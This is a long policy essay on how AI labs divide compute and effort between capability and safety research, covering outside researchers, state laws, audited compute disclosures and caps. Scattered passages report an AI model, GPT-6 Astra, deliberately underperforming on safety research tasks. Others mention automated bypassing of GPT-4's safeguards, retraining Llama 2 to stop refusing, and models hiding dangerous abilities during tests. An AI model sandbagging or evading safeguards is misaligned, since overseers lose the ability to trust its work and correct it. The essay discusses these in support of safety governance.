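Ventures are much easier to forecast than most of what a lab would need to know, because there are many of them, they resemble one another, and their results arrive fairly soon. Even with good data, researchers have trouble finding out why a forecasting agent succeeds. *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents* explains that they can't rerun a forecast about current events, because the world and the web pages an agent reads have since changed, and that hindsight distorts their view of what went wrong. They can use past events instead, but then the agent may find the answer in what it reads.

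*Training AI to do alignment research* suggests a broader test of whether a developer should defer to its AI. The developer would leave all data from after 2020 out of training, then check whether agents could forecast later events better than people and make important discoveries that people have since made. The test would provide good evidence about the agents' general judgement, less about their judgement of unprecedented events, such as a capabilities surge, and none about which values to prefer.

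Professional long-term planners mostly use AI as an assistant. In mid-2025 the OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 experts in strategic foresight, the study of possible futures, from 55 countries. According to the World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025), two thirds used AI in this work, mostly to speed up early research. Almost all said it supplements human insight rather than replacing it. These experts have a stake in that answer, and AI models have improved a great deal since the survey.

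### Scoring arguments

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct attempt to measure the reasoning that strategy needs. The index, which Redwood Research developed with Anthropic, combines three tests of how well models think about questions that nobody can settle by experiment or proof.

The main test has 560 short texts, each defending a position on a subject such as philosophy or AI risk, and 1,461 arguments against them. Models rate the arguments, and their score depends on how closely they match expert ratings. They rate arguments rather than judge whether a position is true because experts agree more easily on whether an argument is good. The second test checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't consider a treaty and a war together more likely than the treaty alone. The third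 has 407 questions about decision theory, the study of rational choice. Most involve situations where someone can predict what the model will do or where the model deals with copies of itself.

The first test makes up 60 percent of the index and the others 20 percent each. Experts don't fully agree with one another, so Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an excellent model would score only about 85 on the first test. The highest realistic score on the index is therefore

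0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected models to start reaching the limit of the main test about a year later.

This weakens the claim that labs neglect strategy because nobody can score it. A small team found a way to score part of it, and a lab could train agents to do better on that part. But Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, so a high score largely means that a model agrees with one researcher and a few colleagues. A model can also be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. A model that judges other people's arguments well may still fail to think of the most important consideration, such as a danger the lab would prefer not to hear about.

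## Whether outsiders can do the neglected research themselves

A university, charity or government could look for dangers that a lab would prefer not to hear about. If enough of them ran automated researchers, the leading lab's choices would matter less, because others could work on the problems it neglected.

Outsiders can already get much of what they would need. Labs sell capable models to almost anyone who can pay. Other companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, and the best of these are only months behind the top labs' models. The top labs use less than half of the world's AI chips. Outsiders could also build better scaffolding, the software that gives agents tools and keeps track of their work, and might then get as much from today's models as a lab gets from its next ones.

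Outsiders can also use proprietary and open models in the same project. In the experiments on ten kinds of misbehaviour, Chen and colleagues used Claude agents as the researchers and a small open model as the subject. An outside team could have paid for access to Claude, downloaded the open model and run most of the project itself.

### How far behind outsiders are

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This gap is similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Another Epoch AI estimate is three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* measures the lag with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On that index, the lag peaked at almost 10 months around December 2024 and had fallen to 3.4 months by June 2026.

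Open models lag further behind on less familiar tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions. The longer figure is probably the better guide for neglected research, which also has few published examples for models to learn from.

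A lag of a few months can make a large difference in a capabilities surge. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models' efficiency at choosing experiments had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If open-weight models follow the same curve four months later, an outsider who uses one needs about 2.5 times as much computing time (2^(4/3)) as someone using the best model to reach the same result. With a lag of nine months, the outsider needs eight times as much.

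All of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed models that are on sale, and a lab's staff may have something better. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) reports that Anthropic had trained a model of its powerful Mythos class by February 2026 and opened it to the public only in June. In the meantime, a few partners used it to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) describes this as one of the decisions Amodei cited to defend the company's safety record. But if Anthropic's researchers used the model during those four months, outsiders who needed an open-weight model were about eight months behind them.

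The lag could grow again. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests closed labs may pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback, which a developer with few users can't match.

Anthropic's agents finished their proof of Fermat's Last Theorem only after switching to the Prove2Me platform, which is good evidence that scaffolding matters. But the lab itself benefited from this tool, and it can usually run any published tool on a better model than outsiders have. A small organisation might also need a couple of years to build a good system. Outsiders would probably keep an advantage longest with tools for problems the lab isn't working on.

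### Computing power outside the top labs

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Chips equivalent to 12 to 16 million H100s were probably running by then, so everyone else had the equivalent of more than six million. One percent of six million would be 60,000, slightly more than the rough estimate of 52,000 for Anthropic's safety teams.

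However, some of these chips are already used to select the posts and advertisements that people see online, and others to run open-weight models or serve smaller AI companies. A university that wants them has to outbid their current users, and the rental price of chips rose by about 30 percent in early 2026. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for one of xAI's data centres and part of another.

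The two companies' share of world compute may also grow. In Epoch AI's illustration, the companies start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. Everyone else would still have almost 12 times as much compute after two and a half years as at the start, so the main difficulty for outsiders is paying for chips.

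Charitable programmes are tiny by comparison. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs a free cluster for safety researchers, which had 256 A100 chips in September 2025. An A100's peak speed is a little under a third of an H100's, so the cluster was equivalent to about 81 H100s.

| Computing power | H100 equivalents | Time to do a year of the cluster's work |
|---|---|---|
| CAIS cluster, September 2025 | 81 | One year |
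| Anthropic's safety teams, rough estimate | 52,000 | 14 hours |
| 1 percent of compute outside the five developers | At least 60,000 | 12 hours or less |
| All of Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1.19 million | 36 minutes |

CAIS was also turning away most new applicants. It accepted outside researchers only if they had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation.

Researchers have still done a lot with this cluster. One team found an automatic way to bypass the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models. Another built a lie detector that asks a model unrelated questions after a suspected lie. A third retrained Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars so that it refused less than 1 percent of harmful instructions. If the 800 chip-hours of training in the experiments by Chen and colleagues were on H100s, the cluster could do all of it in about ten hours.

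Grants are also small. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. If Anthropic's safety teams used about $830 million of compute in the first nine months of 2026, they used $7.5 million worth about every two and a half days. Foresight Institute's *Local Compute* offers grants that cover overheads only up to 10 percent of direct research costs, which may suit a small team better than a university with buildings to maintain.

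Labs also pay for outside researchers' compute. *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute* (Almeida, 2026) describes four-month fellowships that pay $3,850 a week and provide about $15,000 of compute a month. Chen and colleagues' agents cost $4 an hour each, so the compute budget would keep five running day and night, the number they used on each kind of misbehaviour. A fellow would also have to pay for any chips used in training, though.

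### What outsiders can't buy

More money wouldn't give outsiders access to a lab's training system. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods in Anthropic's system, Claude Sonnet 4 improved by only half a point. An outside team could have published the impressive results from small models without finding this out. Outsiders also couldn't have repeated the experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic released only the finished model.

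Outside researchers also don't know what a lab has already tried. If a lab has privately tested 20 methods and found that 18 fail, an outside team that picks one of the 20 at random has a 90 percent chance of repeating a failure. Duplicated work matters less when agents are cheap to run, and an independent check can be useful, but someone still has to spend time on the results.

Outsiders also have to trust agents they didn't train. frmsaul notes that OpenAI caught its model GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks. An outside team that used such a model might see only weak results and wrongly conclude that the problem was hard. Using models from several companies would help, unless they all behaved this way.

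### Anthropic's pause on new models

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a pause that could affect outsiders' access to its models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause covers the general release of new advanced models. Current models stay available, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and may extend the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

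Postponing training should narrow Anthropic's lead over open-weight developers, because its staff can't use a model they haven't trained yet. If open-weight developers kept up their pace while Anthropic made no progress for six weeks, a four-month lag would fall to about two and a half months.

But Amodei says that Anthropic's smaller-scale research will continue and make up "some (but far from all) of the delay" (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws*, 2026). Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) gives an estimate from the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. It estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Amodei was describing the delay to one AI model, so his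 statement and the estimate could both be right.

Holding back a finished model, by contrast, puts outsiders further behind for as long as the pause lasts, if Anthropic's agents can use the model in the meantime. At twice the old pace of progress, a six-week pause would put outsiders behind by what used to be 12 weeks of progress. There may be a good reason for the pause. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reports that Anthropic had restricted Mythos to organisations such as the US government because it was so good at finding security flaws. Governments may therefore get early access when universities don't.

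Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve future models. Lifland's group expects that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group thinks would delay full automation by about two months.

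These delays would help outsiders most if trusted safety researchers could use each new model before the lab's capability researchers did. Evaluators embedded in the lab are there to assess it, so they have little time for neglected research.

### Which questions suit outsiders

How much these disadvantages matter depends on the question.

| Neglected question | What outsiders need | Best place to study it |
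|---|---|---|
| Will a method against deception work on a far more capable model? | The newest models and a way to train them | A lab, or outside with frontier access |
| Does a lab's model have a secret loyalty? | Its weights and training records | Outside the lab's chain of command, with full access |
| How do different companies' AI systems behave together? | Public models from several companies | Outside |
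| Can a new kind of AI be safer from the start? | Small models at first, then a great deal of compute | Outside at first, then a lab |
| Do people become dependent on chatbots? | Volunteers, and preferably companies' data on use | Outside |
| How could a lab's leaders use AI to seize power? | A good public model and experienced people | Outside |
| How fast should labs develop AI? | A good public model, experienced people and some internal data | Outside, with facts from labs |

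A lab has a conflict of interest in the last three questions. It also has no special advantage in studying how different companies' systems interact, since anyone can buy access to several of them. An outsider can practise finding secret loyalties by planting them in an open-weight model, but needs the lab's cooperation to check the lab's own model.

Outsiders may also be better at judging research that is hard to score. A lab's agents can write far more about treaties or coups than its staff can read. Universities and governments already employ lawyers, historians and diplomats who could judge this work, and a public model is good enough for much of the background research.

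They haven't always used these advantages. In the study by Strauss and colleagues, university papers covered high-stakes subjects only slightly more often than company papers did. Researchers who need to publish at conferences have their own reasons to prefer problems with clear scores. A funder could change this by paying for work that conferences rarely accept.

Questions about pace are the hardest to assign to anyone, because answering them requires both independence and secret information. Outsiders can partly get around this by preparing several answers. For example, they could work out what a government should do at the low and high ends of METR's range for Anthropic's speed-up, so that the government could act quickly if it learned the real number.

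### How outside work reaches a lab's agents

Even good research on a public model may have little effect unless a lab uses the results. Publishing a benchmark is the best-supported way to get a lab's attention. Chen and colleagues chose their ten kinds of misbehaviour partly because public benchmarks already measured many of them. Researchers using the CAIS cluster had helped make such problems measurable by building a benchmark that tests whether models deceive, seek power or break ethical rules.

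frmsaul wants a single large benchmark for agents that do safety research. Smaller ones exist, such as AuditBench, which tests ways of auditing a model's alignment, but none is both popular and comprehensive. Labs already build or buy safety research tasks, and at least two small companies specialise in selling them, so outsiders have a commercial way to reach labs as well. frmsaul hopes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would compete for the top score. They might then neglect whatever the benchmark left out, so its designers would need to include problems that labs find unattractive.

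A benchmark may not be enough, since Melting Pot, DeepMind's set of cooperation tests, seems to have been neglected. Redwood Research went further by developing its Conceptual Reasoning Index with Anthropic. That shows a lab will help measure a fuzzy skill, but not that it will assign many agents to questions that need it.

Fellowships put outsiders in direct contact with a lab's staff. Anthropic's fellowship covers model welfare and several subjects that Delaney and colleagues found in few or no company papers, including control and model organisms. But Anthropic chose the subjects, and governance isn't among them. A fellow can probably get more attention for a problem the lab already recognises than for one it has overlooked.

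Researchers are freer to disagree with labs when their grants come from an independent fund. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project therefore supports work outside OpenAI's own agenda, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to assign any agents to follow up on the findings.

Early access to models could help outsiders study problems that appear only in the most capable systems. Anthropic has already shown with Mythos that it can give selected partners a model months before the public gets it. It chose those partners for cyber defence, but it could also choose teams that study deception or interactions among AI systems. If such a team found a serious failure in a model Anthropic was about to release, the company would have an immediate reason to put its own agents on the problem.

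## Whether outsiders can change how a lab divides its effort

If outsiders show that a problem could spoil a launch, the lab has a reason to put its own agents on it. Most neglected questions don't threaten a launch, so outsiders would need some influence over how the lab divides its chips, staff and agents to get them studied there. So far, governments have mostly asked labs for reports rather than seeking that influence.

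### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish frameworks for managing severe risks and to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

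These duties cover risks and incidents, not how a lab divides its effort. Suppose a lab has 50 people studying deception and moves 45 of them to product work. It would have no incident to report, and its framework could still describe the same tests. An auditor in Illinois might notice the change, but would probably have grounds to object only if the lab had promised to keep the team at a certain size.

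The laws may still affect research indirectly. A lab that has to report incidents has more reason to prevent them, so it might give more chips to monitoring its agents. But the lab doesn't have the same reason to work on failures that will appear only in future models, because those don't cause incidents yet.

Whistleblower protection may not do much to change how a lab divides its effort either. Anonymous sources and one of the Superalignment team's leaders, who had resigned, revealed that OpenAI had refused the team's requests for chips. Legal protection is more likely to help an employee who reports a grave danger than one who complains that a team is short of compute.

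### Embedded evaluators

Evaluators inside a lab can see much more than the state laws require it to publish. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on every leading AI company to accept embedded evaluators, who would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November.

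That list of tasks does not include checking how a lab divides its effort. An evaluator who checks commitments can check a safety budget only if the lab has promised one, and Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends a wider scope that covers how a company uses its models internally and how it makes safety decisions. An evaluator with that scope could record which requests for safety research managers refused, which a published percentage would not show.

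Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. But those supervisors have a regulator's authority, whereas METR could publish only what Anthropic didn't remove. Evaluators can give governments, customers and staff a reason to pressure a lab, but they can't reassign its chips to different work.

### Audited compute disclosures

Dean and Larsen's four-step proposal sets out rules that would address allocation directly. Each lab would publish how it divides its compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures.

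The lab records every job that runs on its chips. Suppose an agent on a safety team uses 500 chip-hours to test a lie detector. The log would contain the job's owner, chip type, time, code and data, and the agent that started it. This would let an auditor trace hundreds of jobs back to one person's request. For customers' jobs, the log would also record whether the lab later trains on the conversations.

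AI systems and people classify each job as capability research or another use, and convert hours on different chips into a common unit. Under Dean and Larsen's strict rule, the lie detector counts as capability research if it also helps the lab build more capable models. Spare chips, out-of-service chips and newly installed racks count as idle.

Dean and Larsen want the lab to publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods and an estimate of the error. The lab would also describe about 30 projects from its other research, chosen at random so that a project with twice the compute has twice the chance of selection. They want labs to publish all this where false statements carry penalties, starting with the framework that SB 53 requires and moving to something with more serious liability, such as financial disclosures.

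**Audit.** An independent auditor verifies the figures. Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a lab under pressure could misclassify capability research or use outside chips that the auditor doesn't know about. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if a lab tries hard to cheat.

They don't specify in their summary what the 6 percent is a percentage of. In their example, research other than capability research gets 4 percent of all compute. If the error is 6 percent of all compute, it is larger than this whole category, and a lab could report 4 percent while doing no such research. If the error is 6 percent of each reported figure, the true share is between about 3.8 and 4.2 percent.

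The audit could help enforce a cap in either case. A lab that reports 15 percent for capability research would be using at most 21 percent on the first reading and 15.9 percent on the second, both far below the 66 percent in the example. An audit might therefore be accurate enough to confirm that a lab has slowed down but not that it does any safety research.

Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that other rules would need much the same audit. Suppose a law bars a lab from using its newest model for AI research for two months. An inspector has to know about all the lab's chips to be sure that none is running the model for that purpose. The inspector must also check that the lab isn't doing the research through a model that it or another company sells to the public.

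### A cap on capability research

Once outsiders can trust the figures, the lab can move compute away from capability research, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. Dean and Larsen illustrate this with an invented lab.

| Use of compute | Full speed | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that later feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
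| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the capability total, which falls from 66 to 20 percent. The lab's safety teams could have nearly three times as much compute, but customers get 32 of the 46 points that capability research loses. Classifiers and other research get 7 each.

The actual proposal is stricter than the example. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this is most likely too little to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement.

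The delay depends on how much AI research relies on compute. METR attributed about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this figure leaves out an indirect effect. When AI makes researchers faster, a lab has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments. Tadepalli counts those chips separately and finds that AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration. If Tadepalli is right, a limit on research compute would slow a lab more than one would expect from METR's figure.

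A government could instead make labs wait before they use new models for AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) finds that a cap on AI R&D compute is about as good as a wait, or slightly better. A cap would slow research immediately, while a wait would have more of its effect later. Ideally, elifland and romeo would combine the two.

Delaying only the training of new models would be less effective. Lifland warns that researchers would keep finding better algorithms during the delay and could use them all when training resumed, which might cause a sudden jump in capability. Rivals could also steal the unused algorithms.

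### Gan's model of who gives up compute

A lab can take extra compute for safety from its customers or from capability research. Gan compares the two in a model with three shares: x for capability research, s for safety research and i for customers. Every chip has exactly one use, so

x + s + i = 1

The pace of capability progress is

φ × (x × K)^ε

K is the lab's total compute, so capability research gets x × K. The number φ rises as models improve, because a better model does research faster. The elasticity ε, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the pace responds to compute.

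Suppose ε is one half and the lab cuts capability research from 50 to 25 percent of its compute. The pace of progress falls to 0.5^0.5, or 71 percent, of what it would have been. Gan also assumes that the lab's compute doubles every six months, so after six months 25 percent of it is as much as 50 percent was at the start. Because of that growth, the cut delays the end of an 18-month period of rapid progress by only about four months, instead of the 7.5 months it would if compute stayed constant.

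The same formula gives a rough check on Dean and Larsen's estimate. A cut from 66 to 15 percent would reduce the pace to (15 ÷ 66)^0.5, or about 48 percent of its previous level. With Gan's other assumptions, the 18 months would become about 27. That nine-month delay is fairly close to Dean and Larsen's estimate of a year. But the two estimates aren't independent, because Gan took the 18 months from the AI Futures Project, which also published Dean and Larsen's proposal.

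In Gan's baseline, capability research gets 50 percent of compute, safety 5 percent and customers 45 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Half of what the lab learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, since it comes from studying the models the lab has released. The other half rises with the square root of safety's share of compute.

If customers give up enough compute to raise safety's share to 14.8 percent throughout, the lab learns roughly 36 percent faster and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57.7 percent. The chance falls to 51 percent if the lab instead starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and gradually brings that share back to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. Under either plan, customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the service they would have received during the 18 months. If the chance of catastrophe starts at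 25 percent, the second plan lowers it to 14 percent.

Whether the compute for safety should come from customers depends on how many chips they can use after the period of rapid progress, when capability research no longer needs the chips. If customers can use them all, slowing capability research postpones a large improvement in service, so taking the compute from customers now does less harm. If customers can't use the extra chips, a delay hurts them less, and capability research should give up some compute too. In the baseline, the answer changes when customers can use 63.5 percent of all compute after the period ends.

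The answer also depends on what share of compute capability research starts with. If the share is above 64 percent, cutting it causes so little delay that the extra compute should come from capability research, however much customers can use. In early 2026, at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending went to uses other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that the extra compute there should come from capability research. But not all of those uses are research, so capability research's share could be below 64 percent.

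These results follow from a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan assumes that a regulator can see how the lab uses its compute and can enforce any division of it, and that the lab has no aims of its own.

Gan's model also treats all safety knowledge as one quantity. If the lab takes the compute for extra safety research from customers, capability research continues on schedule, so the whole fall in the chance of catastrophe, from 75 to 51 percent, comes from what the extra safety research discovers. If the lab spent that compute on problems that turned out not to matter, the chance would stay at 75 percent, even if a regulator had secured exactly the division of compute it wanted.

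### Amodei's principles and Anthropic's 14-day wait

In November 2026 Amodei outlined a possible federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. Only the last two would directly limit what a lab does with its agents and chips.

The speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports could grow longer over time. If a model advances the frontier, the company won't use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" during those 14 days.

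That wording leaves Anthropic free to use the model for safety research or for governance and strategy questions. Safety teams could therefore have the best automated researcher for two weeks without competition from capability teams. The rule doesn't require this, and Anthropic could also spend the two weeks preparing capability experiments for the model to run on day 15.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour instead of stopping. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits would add up to 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the proposed law. The actual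 delay would be shorter in either case, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

Anthropic's training delay and its transfer of staff to safety and security work more directly affect how it divides its effort. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that shareholders would punish a lab for a short delay.

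### Rules that depend on a threshold

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in a letter to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. In response, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposed a conditional form of pacing. IFP thinks there is empirical evidence of rapid progress towards automation but that its effects and risks are much less certain, so it doesn't recommend an immediate limit.

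Under one proposal, the government would first identify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a lab crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff to other work, such as helping more people use existing AI, making its models safer, or strengthening society's defences, for example against cyberattacks. Even then, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

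IFP's proposal would cost little if the feared acceleration never came, but the government would need to recognise the threshold in time. To help it prepare, IFP wants Congress to require more transparency about automated research and to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year. Anthropic may spend roughly that much on safety compute in four weeks.

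A lab could respond to IFP's incentives by selling more of its existing AI without doing any more safety research. IFP leaves open which uses would be best and whether the government should try to influence the choice.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a condition that relates more directly to research. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that each lab would adopt limits on its models' capability and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One measure of capability would be pre-training loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A lab that wanted to cross a limit would have a strong reason to assign agents to monitoring.

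However, loss measures progress only in the first stage of training. Labs later use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach it skills such as coding. A lab could therefore improve its models a good deal without crossing a limit on loss, so the rule would need other measurements.

### Objections to limits on compute

A basic complaint about pacing is that nobody has explained what it would involve. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that this confuses both supporters and opponents, and expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a better one first. Dean and Larsen partly answer the complaint with a proposal that specifies what a lab would count and limit, but they aren't very confident in its details.

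**Labs could relabel their work.** A lab under a cap would have a strong incentive to describe capability research as safety research. Westover and Sheffield intend their strict definition to prevent this, and they suggest dropping some of the exemptions, including the one for narrow safety work, if auditors still can't agree.

A strict definition would make cheating harder, but it would also change which safety research a lab does. Research on supervising stronger models might fall under the cap and have to compete with capability teams for 15 percent of the lab's compute, while a study of how AI could help someone seize power would not. The definition could therefore favour governance questions and take compute away from some of the most important technical ones.

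In Gan's model, when a regulator must fix the division of compute in advance, not knowing whether safety research also advances capability can raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.9 percentage points. Learning whether safety research is unusually unproductive wouldn't reduce that worst case at all. This supports spending money to classify research carefully, even though the boundary between safety and capability work will remain disputed.

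A cap on American labs might let Chinese labs catch up. Parrack (2026) replies in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than being a few months ahead in research. With more compute, a country can run more automated researchers, more experiments and more AI workers throughout its economy.

How well this reply works depends partly on whether China combines its compute. Suppose the United States has 9 units of compute, divided equally among five labs, and China puts its single unit into one project. If the American labs spend 15 percent on capability research, each uses 0.27 units and together they use 1.35. If the Chinese project spends 66 percent, it uses 0.66 units, which is less than the American total but more than twice what any one American lab uses. A cap would be safer for the American lead if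 the labs could share some results, or if the government could relax the cap when a rival came close.

The objection is weaker for competition among American companies. A lab that adopts a cap alone may fall behind the others, but a law that caps them all at the same share will slow them all down. The lab with the most chips will still keep its advantage.

**Governments could choose badly.** Officials might direct research towards the latest scandal, or use a safety law to punish a company they dislike. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers letting labs advance when the assessed risk is low. It describes this system as ideal if a government ran it well, because labs would have a reason to choose safer methods even if those were ten times less efficient. But judgements of risk are subjective, which makes the system more vulnerable to incompetent or malicious officials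 than a simple limit on compute would be.

Governments could set only how much effort a lab gives each kind of research. An official can enforce a 15 percent cap without having an opinion about deception or model welfare. But the lab would still choose which safety problems to work on, and it has its own reasons to avoid some of them. It may be better to let several agencies and independent funders choose problems separately, so that one bad judgement doesn't determine the whole agenda.

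### Amounts and problems

Almost all of these rules set amounts. The disclosures and the cap are measured in chip-hours, and the waiting period in days. Proposals for minimum safety budgets do too. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes a more gradual version. Labs would have to give safety 25 percent of their compute by the time a model scored 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more after that. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169.

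A lab could obey all these rules and still neglect the same problems. Suppose the lab in Dean and Larsen's example puts its extra 7 percent of compute into reducing sycophancy and jailbreaks, work that is easy to score and pleases customers. Its disclosure would look excellent even if nobody had studied cooperation between different companies' AI systems.

The descriptions of 30 random projects come closer than the rest of the proposal to revealing such gaps. If a problem gets 1 percent of the compute for other research, it has a 26 percent chance of appearing in any one report and will almost certainly appear within a year of fortnightly reports. But a strategy question might get only 0.01 percent. It would have about a 7.5 percent chance of appearing in a year of reports, so outsiders couldn't tell a lab that studied the question from one that ignored it. A second sample that gave every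 project the same chance of being picked, regardless of its compute, would reveal these gaps better.

To get a particular question studied, somebody has to name it. A government could pay for the research, require labs to answer the question before they use a model, or publish a list of questions it wants them to study. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each method would work for three neglected questions.

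| Neglected question | Directed funding | Required safety case | Public research agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a method against deception work on a far more capable model? | Only with access to a lab's models | Probably the best method | Helps if the lab is already interested |
| How could a lab's leaders use AI to seize power? | Probably the best method | Only if the case must cover the lab's own leaders | Easy for the leaders to ignore |
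| How do different companies' AI systems behave together? | Probably the best method | Weak, because each lab studies its own model | Could help labs to coordinate |

**Directed funding.** IFP recommends federal research programmes at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the National Science Foundation, along with philanthropic prizes, to support technology for verifying how people use AI chips. A lab has little commercial reason to develop this technology, since it would make the lab easier to regulate. A prize works best if the judges can test each entry, for example by hiding a training run in a data centre and seeing who detects it. A question about power needs a grant and experienced reviewers instead.

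A government could also pay a lab to run its own agents on a question. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on misbehaviour, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, so $1 million would pay for about 1,000 such runs, not counting chips for training. Judging the results would probably cost more. The contract should require the lab to publish all the results so that it can't withhold the ones it dislikes. Governments shouldn't rely on a lab to investigate its own leaders.

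A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Requiring one can change how a lab divides its effort, because an unanswered question delays something the lab wants. If a regulator asks how the lab knows that its new model isn't hiding dangerous abilities during tests, and the lab can't answer, it has to assign agents to that problem or do without the model. Anthropic's safety staff could make a similar argument for more chips until the company gave up its commitment to pause.

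In the AI Futures Project's worked example, requiring safety cases lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. These figures are judgements about a scenario, and the benefit would depend on how strict the regulator was. A lab could have its agents write hundreds of pages of plausible argument, and a small agency might miss a weak step. The regulator would need independent experts and its own agents, which the lab hadn't trained.

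The requirement should also cover the use of models inside the lab. If it applied only to public releases, the lab could use its best automated researcher for months before having to meet it. Questions beyond the safety of one model, such as what different countries should agree on, would still need another method, because a lab can show that its model is under control without considering them.

A public list of important research questions takes little effort to write, but labs don't have to follow it. It might still help when a lab has overlooked a question rather than avoided it, or when researchers inside the lab want support for a project. AI institutes from several countries could write the list together so that it doesn't depend on one government's interests.

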